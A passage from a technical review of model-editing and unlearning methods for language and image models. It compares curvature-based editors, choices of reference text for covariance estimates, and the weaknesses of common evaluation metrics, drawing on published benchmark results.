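The sum runs over the edited matrices. For each matrix, κ is the largest curvature still permitted, which is the product of the largest remaining eigenvalues of C and G. The bound depends on the size of the update as well as its direction. CurvDelta does not explicitly limit the size, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine it.

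### Learning new skills and removing knowledge

Xiao and colleagues tested CurvDelta on larger changes than fact edits. In one set of experiments, they trained models on about 100,000 mathematics or programming examples and checked what general knowledge survived, using three question-answering tests. The preservation set was 256 web texts. One baseline, replay, mixes examples from the preservation set into the training data. These are the average scores for Llama-2-7B:

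| Method | Mathematics | Knowledge after mathematics | Programming | Knowledge after programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 45.6 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| CurvLoRA | 33.3 | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.4 |

CurvDelta had the best programming results, but replay beat it on both measures in mathematics. On the smaller Gemma-3-1B, training on the mathematics task with replay lowered the general-knowledge score from 24.2 to 14.4, compared with 18.1 for plain fine-tuning and 22.9 for CurvDelta. So the curvature restriction seems more dependable than replay, though not always better.

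The other experiments removed knowledge from models. TOFU is a set of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. Its forget quality score is the logarithm of a p-value from a test of whether the model behaves like one retrained without those authors. Values near zero are best. MUSE Books checks whether a model can still recite the books it should forget and whether it keeps related knowledge. The table gives results with SimNPO, one of three training objectives, for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for MUSE with Llama-2-7B.

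| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | MUSE recitation | MUSE retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −26.8 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 69.1 |
| Retrained without the data | n/a | 64.6 | 14.2 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuning | −1.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 46.8 |
| LoRA | −13.5 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 53.4 |
| CrispEdit | −1.9 | 42.0 | 14.3 | 53.8 |
| CurvLoRA | −3.7 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| CurvDelta | −1.1 | 63.2 | 11.6 | 55.8 |

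On TOFU, CurvDelta was about as good at forgetting as the best alternatives and lost almost no utility. Its preservation set came from TOFU's own retain set, which resembles the test much more closely than Wikipedia resembles GSM8K. On MUSE, CurvDelta stopped the model from reciting the text it was meant to forget, but kept far less knowledge than retraining did. When the objective was changed to GradDiff, CurvDelta's forget quality on TOFU fell to −228.7, while utility held at 65.5. The curvature restriction protected other knowledge but could not make up for an objective that suppresses the forgotten answers too strongly.

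Two ablations on a 3-billion-parameter Llama help explain these results. In the first, Xiao and colleagues replaced the flat directions with an equal number of random or steep ones. The models then forgot less and lost utility at the highest learning rate, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number. In the second, they applied CurvDelta's projectors to the gradients instead of the update, which left Adam free to drift. Utility dropped by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, though forgetting also got worse. Adam's drift is a flaw in CrispEdit, but this test gives little reason to think it caused the large loss of utility in the table.

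### What the guarantees assume

The bound on KL divergence assumes that a local quadratic formula describes the effect of the whole update. Xiao and colleagues tested this assumption in nine CurvLoRA runs, and the measured divergence exceeded the bound every time, by factors of about 2,400 to one million. They note that the measured and predicted values rise and fall together, and describe the formula as operating on a smaller numerical scale.

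A constant scale error can't fully explain the gap between the quadratic estimate and the measured divergence. Raising the learning rate fivefold at γ = 0.5 increased the estimate 16-fold but only about doubled the measured divergence. The estimate can therefore help rank settings, but I wouldn't use it to guarantee that an update stays within a given tolerance. Xiao and colleagues criticize ordinary penalties because the actual drift is known only after training, but this is also true of their own method.

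Both methods also assume that changes to different layers don't interact. Like MEMIT, K-FAC computes a separate penalty for each layer's change and adds them up, so it underestimates the total when the changes reinforce one another. The true total can be at most the estimate multiplied by the number of edited matrices, which is about 200 in the CurvLoRA runs, so interactions alone don't explain the gap either.

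CrispEdit has no numerical guarantee of this kind. In the same setting, its divergence on the retain set was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for plain fine-tuning and 0.15 for CurvDelta. CrispEdit still scored higher than fine-tuning on utility, 61.5 against 58.1, so which of the two changed the model more depends on whether change is measured by divergence or by the benchmark.

Finally, both methods need a representative preservation set, and even with one, averaging can hide directions that matter to only a few examples, as it can for FisherEdit. Suppose each of 1,000 examples depends on a different direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the others. The average curvature along each of these directions is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average ten times as high, so an editor would forbid changes along it first.

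Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in a real model. They estimated K-FAC curvature for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens and deleted the flattest components of the weights in three layers, keeping those that held 60% of the curvature. The damage depended heavily on the task:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
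|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on facts barely fell for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest relations.

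Deleting these components is much harsher than adding an edit to them, and CrispEdit's GSM8K scores show that edits along flat directions can leave arithmetic intact. But if a model stores its less common facts in flat directions, CrispEdit can overwrite them, which may be why it preserved general abilities much better than neighboring facts. A larger sample of the same text would not fix this, because each rare fact would still make up the same small share of the average.

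## Choosing the reference text: Wikipedia, training data or the model's own output

Most editors still estimate the key covariance C from English Wikipedia, as ROME did. *AnyEdit++* keeps MEMIT's 100,000 Wikipedia samples and its penalty strength of 15,000. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* says the keys must reflect the languages being edited, but estimates C from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues tested the choice of text by changing only the text and keeping the editors the same. Because output weights cancel in an exact edit, the text can affect such an edit only through C.

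### Wikipedia against the training data

Kwon and colleagues first tested OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Its developers published its pretraining data, so the team could build a covariance from the mixture the model had learned from. They took 100,000 tokens from each of the mixture's five parts, computed a covariance for each, and summed these weighted by each part's share: 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia. They also tried the Wikipedia portion of Dolma (a curated collection of training text) and text that the model wrote itself, which is the basis of their method, Moir.

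The table shows the results after MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. Specificity here is the share of neighboring prompts on which the model gives the full correct answer.

| Reference text | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | n/a | n/a | 59.2 | 39.0 | 77.3 |
| Wikipedia | 44.3 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 14.0 | 35.2 |
| Wikipedia portion of Dolma | 38.3 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 23.2 | 37.8 |
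| Pretraining mixture | 38.6 | 45.5 | 55.2 | 23.8 | 48.5 |
| The model's own text | 38.6 | 42.9 | 54.8 | 26.8 | 48.3 |

When MEMIT used Wikipedia as the reference text, the model lost more than half its arithmetic ability and almost two thirds of its programming ability, but only about a tenth of its MMLU score. Using the pretraining mixture instead preserved a good part of the arithmetic and programming ability, but made the edits worse. Efficacy, measured here as the share of the new answers' tokens that the model predicts correctly, fell from 83% to 79%, and generalization fell by almost 6 points.

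Mathematics and code make up less than 3% of the mixture, but they can still matter because the formula inverts C, and a small share of new text can multiply a small entry. Suppose keys have three entries and Wikipedia gives C = diag(100, 0.01, 0.1). For an edit that raises the output by 1 at the key (1, 1, 1), covariance weighting puts 91% of the change on the second weight. The output at a code key of (0, 3, 0) then changes by 2.7. If 2% of the reference text is code with such keys, the second entry of C rises from 0.01 to 0.19. The edit now puts only 34% of the change on the second weight, and the output at the code key changes by 1.0. Nearly all the rest falls on the third weight, so the output at a key of (0, 0, 1) changes by 0.66 instead of 0.09.

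The Dolma row doesn't fit this explanation very well. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model solved 23 with the usual Wikipedia sample, 38 with Dolma's Wikipedia and 39 with the full mixture, so nearly all the improvement in programming appeared with encyclopedia text alone. Kwon and colleagues take this row as confirmation that the problem is the kind of text, not the particular copy of Wikipedia. That is reasonable for GSM8K, where Dolma's Wikipedia recovered only 2.6 of the 13.3 points, but not for HumanEval.

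Sample size may be part of the explanation. The usual Wikipedia sample has about 55 million tokens, while each part of the mixture had 100,000. Keys in this model have 11,008 entries, so even if the keys were independent and varied equally in all directions, 100,000 of them would give variance estimates between 0.45 and 1.77 times the true value. Edit strength may also matter, because at a fixed penalty strength the share of each intended change that MEMIT makes depends on C and so varies with the text. All the alternatives scored lower on the new facts, and a weaker edit does less damage in any direction, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit on OLMo-2 came from better directions rather than smaller edits.

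### Letting the model write the text

Few developers publish their training data, so the training mixture is seldom an option. Moir needs only the model. It draws one token uniformly at random from the vocabulary and lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, sampling each from the model's full, unmodified distribution. After 100,000 such samples, it runs the text through the model, collects the key at every token and averages k kᵀ as usual. Kwon and colleagues did not filter or deduplicate the text. They got 17 million tokens from OLMo-2, 24 million from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 million from Qwen3-8B, and estimated that the process takes about two hours and is done once per model.

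Sampling starts from a random token because a chat model with nothing to continue behaves as though someone had asked it a question. When Kwon and colleagues gave OLMo-2 only the marker for the start of a text, over 52% of the samples opened with the marker for the assistant's turn, and many continued with "Certainly!" or a worked mathematics problem. With a random first token, no opening accounted for more than 0.66% of samples, and the model wrote database queries, web pages, chemistry text in French, quiz questions and a fragment of sports news.

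A single random token is a better starting point for generating the reference text than several in a row. Most strings of random tokens are nonsense that did not appear in the training data, and they stay in the context and affect everything that follows. After a single odd token, the model soon returns to ordinary text.

The comparison of reference texts used OLMo-2, edited with MEMIT in batches of four sizes. The score is the harmonic mean of six ability tests, so it falls close to zero if any one ability collapses.

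| Start of each sample | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random token | 0.908 | 0.810 | 0.555 | 0.155 | 0.607 |
| Two | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.571 | 0.077 | 0.578 |
| Three | 0.942 | 0.791 | 0.466 | 0.100 | 0.575 |
| Four | 0.931 | 0.801 | 0.511 | 0.019 | 0.565 |
| None | 0.932 | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.041 | 0.544 |

Some randomness helped on average, but the evidence for using exactly one token is weaker. That version came last at 1,000 edits, and much of its lead comes from the results at 5,000 edits, where every version had lost most of its abilities.

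### Has post-training moved the model?

Kwon and colleagues give a second reason to prefer the model's own text. After pretraining, developers train a chat model further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. This changes the keys the model produces, so Kwon and colleagues argue that even the exact pretraining mixture reflects the model as it was before this further training.

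As evidence, they compared how predictable each text is to OLMo-2. For each of 3,000 documents per source, they computed the average loss per token. They then compared the distribution of these averages with that of the post-training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Moir's text was closest to the post-training data, while Wikipedia, web pages and mathematical text were roughly three to four times as far away.

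To connect this with editing, they cite a bound on the difference between two covariances:

‖C_q − C_p‖ ≤ 2√2 M² √JSD(q, p)

Here q and p are two distributions over texts, and M is the length of the longest key. The bound uses the divergence between q and p, but Kwon and colleagues measured the divergence between the distributions of the texts' losses. Reducing each document to one number can lower the divergence but not raise it, so the measured value may be far too low for the bound. For example, a cookery column and a court ruling can be equally predictable and still produce different keys. Comparing the covariances directly, for instance through the largest generalized eigenvalue of the pair, would be a better test.

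The edited models don't give the argument much support either. If post-training had moved the keys a long way, Moir should clearly beat the pretraining mixture. After 2,000 MEMIT edits on OLMo-2, the two were level on GSM8K, and Moir led by five problems on HumanEval. After 5,000, the mixture was slightly ahead on GSM8K (5.1% against 3.0%) and Moir on HumanEval (4.8% against 1.8%). The small sample behind the mixture may have lowered its scores, but so far the safest conclusion is that the model's own text is about as good as its training data, which is still useful when the training data are secret.

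### Results on three models

Kwon and colleagues put the most emphasis on their result for Qwen3-8B after AlphaEdit wrote 20,000 edits in one batch. GSM8K accuracy fell from 88.2% before editing to 79.9% with Moir and 10.9% with Wikipedia. The table shows other runs for context, with the Wikipedia score first and the Moir score second in each cell.

| Model | Editor and edits | Efficacy | Specificity | GSM8K |
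|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT, one batch of 1,000 | 95.2 / 95.9 | 46.1 / 46.6 | 50.8 / 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MEMIT, one batch of 5,000 | 76.7 / 71.8 | 41.2 / 39.0 | 31.9 / 68.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | AlphaEdit, one batch of 10,000 | 36.0 / 36.4 | 74.8 / 71.8 | 76.1 / 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaEdit, one batch of 10,000 | 45.9 / 41.5 | 74.1 / 73.0 | 74.4 / 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlphaEdit, one batch of 10,000 | 62.0 / 47.4 | 59.1 / 61.9 | 2.6 / 75.9 |
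| OLMo-2-7B | AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence | 72.5 / 85.2 | 60.5 / 45.1 | 73.9 / 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence | 82.9 / 78.4 | 53.6 / 43.3 | 66.4 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence | 81.4 / 85.3 | 57.3 / 36.9 | 0.2 / 56.5 |

The first row is the best evidence that the text itself matters. On Llama, Moir preserved more arithmetic and wrote the new facts slightly better, so weaker edits can't explain the difference. The HumanEval score was also higher with Moir, at 51.8% compared with 27.4% for Wikipedia. But the protection didn't last. After 2,000 edits, GSM8K on Llama was 37.5% with Moir and 4.0% with Wikipedia, and after 5,000 both were at or near zero.

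The 20,000-edit result looks less impressive given its low efficacy. Even with Wikipedia, the edited Qwen predicted only 39% of the new answers' tokens correctly. With Moir, efficacy had dropped from 73% at 5,000 edits to 47% at 10,000, while GSM8K rose from 74.6% at 5,000 edits to 75.9% at 10,000 and 79.9% at 20,000. It is hard to see why more edits would improve arithmetic unless the editor was changing the model less. The sequential run on Qwen is better evidence for the method, since efficacy stayed high with both texts and GSM8K was 56.5% against 0.2%.

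With AlphaEdit, the choice of reference text made little difference to GSM8K scores on OLMo-2 and Llama. This fits the earlier finding that AlphaEdit's projector is close to the identity on some models, so changing the text has little effect on the edit. The text made more difference on Qwen. If more of Qwen's directions exceed the threshold when the covariance comes from Moir, the projector would block more changes, which could explain both the weaker edits in a batch and the better arithmetic.

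In the sequential AlphaEdit runs, specificity fell on all three models when Moir replaced Wikipedia, by 15 points on OLMo-2, 10 on Llama and 20 on Qwen. Kwon and colleagues hardly discuss this drop. They describe Moir as a strict improvement on average, using a score that combines specificity with four other measures. On OLMo-2 that score rose from 0.405 to 0.445 because gains on the new facts outweighed the loss on neighboring ones. Stronger edits may explain some of the damage, but efficacy also fell on Llama. A simpler explanation is that Wikipedia has more names and facts like the neighboring ones in CounterFact than text that is partly program code. As in the three-entry example, protecting one direction pushed the change into another.

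MEMIT is much more fragile when it writes edits one at a time. On OLMo-2 with Wikipedia, GSM8K dropped from 75.9% after 100 edits to 0.4% after 200, and Kwon and colleagues report that Moir delayed the collapse. On Qwen with Wikipedia, GSM8K was still 74.1% after 5,000 sequential MEMIT edits, which contradicts their statement that the Wikipedia version collapsed within 1,000 edits on all three models. With Moir, Qwen scored 86.3%. The difference on HumanEval was larger, 35.3% with Wikipedia against 58.5% with Moir.

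### Abilities the model seldom shows

Kwon and colleagues tested only two editors, on chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They expect other covariance-based editors to benefit too but haven't checked, and they leave larger models and models without post-training to later work. They don't claim that self-generated text is the best possible choice, and they say a better external mixture might close part of the gap.

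They caution that if post-training has narrowed a model's output too far, its samples may contain few examples of specialized or rare abilities. Even without extreme narrowing, the average gives rare inputs little weight, as it does with Wikipedia. At MEMIT's usual penalty strength, an ability that takes up about seven of OLMo-2's 100,000 samples counts only as much as a single edited fact. How often a model produces something after a random token also has no particular relation to how often people ask for it. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records would care about text that the model might almost never write unprompted.

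The alternative is to choose reference text that suits the task. *MuEdit* (2026), a method for editing several kinds of behavior in one model, gives each task its own reference corpus of 10,000 examples: Chinese Wikipedia for Chinese facts, film reviews for sentiment and source code for questions about programs. This protects rare uses if someone anticipates them.

### Masked text for diffusion language models

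The same corpus can also produce different keys, depending on how the model processes it. A masked diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the visible words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Its input nearly always has gaps during generation, so keys from complete text may differ from the keys it produces then.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, built this into the covariance. They took 100,000 passages from WikiText-103, a Wikipedia corpus, and hid between 15% and 75% of the tokens at random, twice for each passage. They collected keys only at the visible tokens, about 5 million per layer. They then edited LLaDA-8B on CounterFact with three versions of C, keeping everything else the same. "Unrelated text" is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top continuation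 didn't change.

| Covariance | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | 97.2 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 83.4 |
| Complete text | 97.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 88.0 |
| Masked text | 98.1 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 89.9 |

Masking improved every score. Using a covariance at all left efficacy unchanged, but it improved the scores on paraphrases, neighboring facts and unrelated text by more than masking did. Masking is an easy gain for anyone who edits such a model, since it requires no new data. The first two rows also bear on the argument for the identity matrix in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. In that paper, covariance weighting made edits less likely to carry over to new phrasings, but here it raised the paraphrase score by almost 6 points. Guo and colleagues average the edited key over many masked versions of the sentence, which may remove the small differences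 between phrasings that C⁻¹ would otherwise amplify.

### Hand-written lists in image models

People who edit image generators often list what they want to keep instead of using a corpus. They usually want to remove something, such as an artist's style, from a model that generates images from text. The edited matrices are in the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the image, and the keys are the vectors that represent the words of the prompt.

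*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) takes one list of concepts to change and another to preserve. If the columns of K are the keys to change, R holds the requested changes and the columns of P are the keys to preserve, the update is

ΔW = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + P Pᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with the list in place of Wikipedia, plus a small isotropic penalty that keeps the matrix invertible. If the list is empty, only the penalty remains, and the method reduces to an older one called TIME.

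A list gives a rare concept the same weight as a common one, which no average over ordinary text can do. In the earlier two-entry layer, with a requested change of 1 at the key (1, 1) and λ = 0.01, an empty list gives an update of about (0.5, 0.5), which moves a concept with the key (0, 3) by 1.5. Adding that concept to the list changes the update to about (0.99, 0.001), and the concept moves by only 0.003. But any unlisted concept whose key lies along the first direction now moves almost twice as far as before. The list has to cover every concept the edit might affect, and its author has to guess which those are.

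Later methods have mostly kept the lists and changed the update. Like *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, *Empty SPACE* (2026) replaces each erased concept with a guide concept, but it repeats the closed-form step to produce a matrix with many zero weights. MACE, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) places in the same family, removes up to 100 concepts by training a small add-on for each and merging them with a closed formula. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't work on image generators that produce a picture piece by piece. It also finds that closed-form methods differ in how well they isolate a concept without harming unrelated features.

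An editor of language models could combine the two approaches. Sequential editors already do so for earlier edits, because their term for those edits is a list of keys to preserve, each with full weight. An editor could add keys from a few hundred medical summaries or Lithuanian sentences in the same way and still use a broad corpus for everything else.

### How CrispEdit kept arithmetic with Wikipedia

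If Wikipedia leaves arithmetic exposed, CrispEdit should have damaged it. Yet Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia samples, and after 3,000 edits in one batch Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored at least 74.0% on GSM8K. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, 3,000 MEMIT edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left GSM8K at zero with Wikipedia and at only 11.3% with Moir. The choice of text therefore made much less difference than the choice between these two editors. Several things differ between the experiments:

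- CrispEdit's metric includes how sensitive the predictions are to each change in a layer's output, and MEMIT's doesn't. Some of that sensitivity may be common to all kinds of text, in which case Wikipedia would be enough to reveal it.
- CrispEdit changed layers 19 to 23 of Llama. Kwon and colleagues changed layers 3 to 8, where a disturbance passes through many more layers before it reaches the output.
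- CrispEdit trains directly on the new answers for at most 25 steps and can stop early once the loss is low. MEMIT first fixes a target vector and then moves the weights toward it, whether or not a smaller change would have produced the answer.
- Ikram and colleagues scored 200 GSM8K questions. Kwon and colleagues used the full test and required an exact match, so a model that still reasoned correctly but lost the expected format would fail. They acknowledge that their scores don't separate the two.

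CrispEdit kept most of the model's arithmetic even after 10,000 edits, so the number of edits explains little. Editing the late layers can't fully explain this result either, because the same training without the projection damaged arithmetic badly. LocBF-FT, which uses no reference text, left arithmetic intact, so an editor can preserve it without any text that contains it.

AlphaEdit appears in both papers, and its results differ almost as much. With Wikipedia as the reference text, the edited model scored 37.5% on GSM8K after 3,000 sequential CounterFact edits in one paper and 66.4% after 5,000 in the other. The models were closely related, but Kwon and colleagues tuned the null-space threshold for each model, while Ikram and colleagues used published settings. Such a large gap with the same editor and the same kind of text is a reason to doubt that Wikipedia causes every collapse in arithmetic.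 Running MEMIT and CrispEdit on the same layers, each with Wikipedia and with the model's own text, would show how much of the damage the text causes.

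## What evaluators miss when tests resemble the preservation set

Engineers who write software to solve inverse problems usually test it on simulated measurements first. Using the same physical model to generate the measurements and to invert them is called the inverse crime, and it tends to make the result look good even when the model is wrong about the real world. *The inverse crime*, by Wirgin, traces the phrase to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who want simulated data to come from a solver with "no connection" to the one under test.

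Wirgin thinks the warning against testing a method on data generated by its own model goes too far, and gives the example of locating a mirror from the wave it reflects. Even when the same formula generates and inverts the data, infinitely many positions fit, spaced half a wavelength apart. The test therefore reveals a real ambiguity, which a second frequency resolves. A same-model test can reveal a fault in this way, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works.

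Researchers change the model that generates the test data. For electrical imaging of the body, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer grid that doesn't just subdivide the software's own grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains on waves simulated with an eighth-order numerical scheme and tests on waves from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that its synthetic data could count as an inverse crime, but reports that its comparison of methods held when the width of the filter used to generate the test data varied.

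### The same mistake in weight editing

A weight editor chooses an update that minimizes measured change on the preservation set, so a good score on similar text mostly confirms that the minimization worked. For an exact covariance-weighted edit of one fact, the evaluator can calculate the result without running the test, because ROME's formula fixes the average squared change on the reference keys at ‖r‖² / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*), where r is the requested change. A large new sample from the same source would give almost the same number, however much the edit changed the model's behavior on computer code.

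Few evaluators reuse the preservation set itself, but more take the reference keys from Wikipedia and then test specificity on encyclopedic facts. Kwon and colleagues note that the usual test also draws its facts from the same distribution as the edits, so it can't detect the collapse of an unrelated ability. Their results show that a good specificity score can be misleading. After 3,000 MEMIT edits on OLMo-2, Wikipedia gave the best specificity of three reference texts (43.7%) but the worst HumanEval score (7.3%), while the model's own text gave the worst specificity (40.9%) and the best HumanEval score (15.8%). After 1,000 edits, however, both tests ranked the three texts in the same order.

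### Mentioning the edited fact first

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced CounterFact+, an early attempt at a harder specificity test. It puts the edited statement in front of each ordinary test prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the correct answer to the edited one on these prompts after a single edit.

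| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with a size limit | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, because a false statement in the prompt is misleading by itself. The model lost 46 points after editing with ROME and 42 after editing with MEMIT, so these edits made it considerably easier to mislead. It lost only 25 after editing with the size-limited editor.

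A metric based on reference keys can't prevent an edit from damaging predictions about another subject when the edited subject appears earlier in the prompt. The edited subject's token receives the full requested change, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. A prediction about Montesquieu, for example, can change even if the update does nothing at Montesquieu's own key.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an edit, because the specificity score compares only two answers. When ROME edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, for instance, the model also became more likely to say "Vatican". On GPT-J, the divergence rose from CounterFact to CounterFact+ by a factor of about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for size-limited fine-tuning.

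The published divergences are too small to be correct as absolute values. On CounterFact+, ROME changed the average probability gap between the correct and edited answers from 0.11 to −0.12. By Pinsker's inequality, a change that large requires an average divergence of at least 0.026, but the reported figure is 0.000018. Division by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens, would explain the discrepancy without affecting comparisons between editors.

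### Changes that accuracy hides

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. They varied the penalty strength λ and scored each edited model on prompts about neighboring facts.

| λ | Correct answer preferred to edited one | Top next token unchanged | KL divergence |
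|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 0.127 |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the usual λ of 15,000, the standard specificity score fell by less than 2 points, but the model's top next token changed on 23% of the prompts. On zsRE, the standard score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, and the top token changed on 56% of the prompts.

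The choice of score also affects comparisons between editors. AlphaEdit and MEMIT had almost the same specificity on CounterFact (87.2% and 87.7%), but AlphaEdit's divergence was higher (0.63 against 0.43). Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on CounterFact and zsRE and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.75 when editors were ranked by KL divergence and −0.09 when they were ranked by the scores that compare given answers on CounterFact and count correct answer tokens on zsRE.

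They also argue for KL divergence because it ranks the settings of λ in the same order as the average change on the reference keys. This comes close to the inverse crime, because a test that tracked the penalty perfectly would miss whatever the penalty misses. They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't fully determine specificity. The agreement between datasets is better evidence for KL divergence.

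KL divergence measures change, which isn't always harmful. A model that now answers "MIT" where it used to write "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" has a new top token but the same knowledge. Accuracy still helps separate harmful changes from harmless ones, so evaluators need both metrics.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

The rise on zsRE is less surprising given how the test works. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the recorded answer one token at a time and checks whether the model's top prediction matches each next token. After "Massachusetts", the tokens for "Institute of Technology" are likely whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama's own answers were consistent with the recorded ones on only about a third of 2,000 zsRE specificity questions. Its token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions it answered consistently and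 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly distinguishes knowledge from familiar phrasing.

In free generation, the model reads its own earlier tokens, so one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a model has a teacher-forced accuracy of 95%, meaning it predicts each token correctly 95% of the time when everything before it is correct. If the errors are independent, it writes a 20-token answer without a mistake only 36% of the time.

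*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) is best known for showing that edit success fell from about 96% in the usual tests to 38.5% under more realistic conditions. It also measured damage to unrelated answers after 1,000 sequential edits. Each table cell gives the share of unrelated zsRE answers that survived, first with teacher forcing and then with free generation.

| Editor | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
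|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 42.0 / 7.2 | 57.3 / 20.4 | 12.7 / 0.4 |
| ROME | 2.8 / 0.1 | 5.2 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 3.0 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| WISE (separate memory) | 67.6 / 18.4 | 21.4 / 0.3 | 74.3 / 10.4 |
| GRACE (edits stored outside the weights) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Badly damaged models looked only partly damaged under teacher forcing. But the second test also adds instructions to the prompt, lets the model generate until it stops on its own, and uses another language model as the judge, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of teacher forcing.

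Yang and colleagues tested separately how free generation and the stopping point affect edit success scores on Llama-3-8B. For ROME, with no instructions in the prompt, switching to free generation lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model stop on its own, instead of cutting the output at the length of the correct answer, lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often repeated the answer or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This extra text is also collateral change if the unedited model doesn't produce it, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model did, so the edits may not be responsible for all of it.

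Some editing researchers have since adopted free generation for evaluation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes it a core part of the evaluation because, after aggressive updates, methods that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse without it.

### Damage to abilities, people and code

Gu, Xu and colleagues helped establish the practice of testing edited models on more than facts in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024). They applied four editors to three models and tested the results on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis. Performance generally declined as edits accumulated. The most striking drop, to almost zero on every task after one edit, came from the editor KN, not from ROME or MEMIT. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, one edit changed 20% of the entries in the edited matrix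 by more than 7.7% of their original values, and 15 edits changed 73% of them by that much.

Specificity tests use prompts about other subjects, so they can miss damage to the model's recall of other facts about the edited subject. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) tested for this damage with 3,516 edits to facts about people. After one edit to the gender of the physicist Arthur Schawlow, GPT-J wrote that Schawlow "is a female cat". Across the gender edits, GPT-J's accuracy on the person's field of work fell from 24% to 7% with MEMIT and to 17% with size-limited fine-tuning. With MEMIT, the same accuracy fell by 32 points on Llama 2 but only 6 on the chat version.

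Three annotators also compared 252 pairs of texts from before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits moved Europeans to Asia, the Middle East or Africa, so the results don't show what the reverse edits would do. A single specificity score would count all these changes the same as any other wrong answer. Halevy and colleagues broke down the results for other subjects by race and type of fact, and found that MEMIT had lowered Mistral-instruct's confidence in the correct answer in a third of the 30 combinations.

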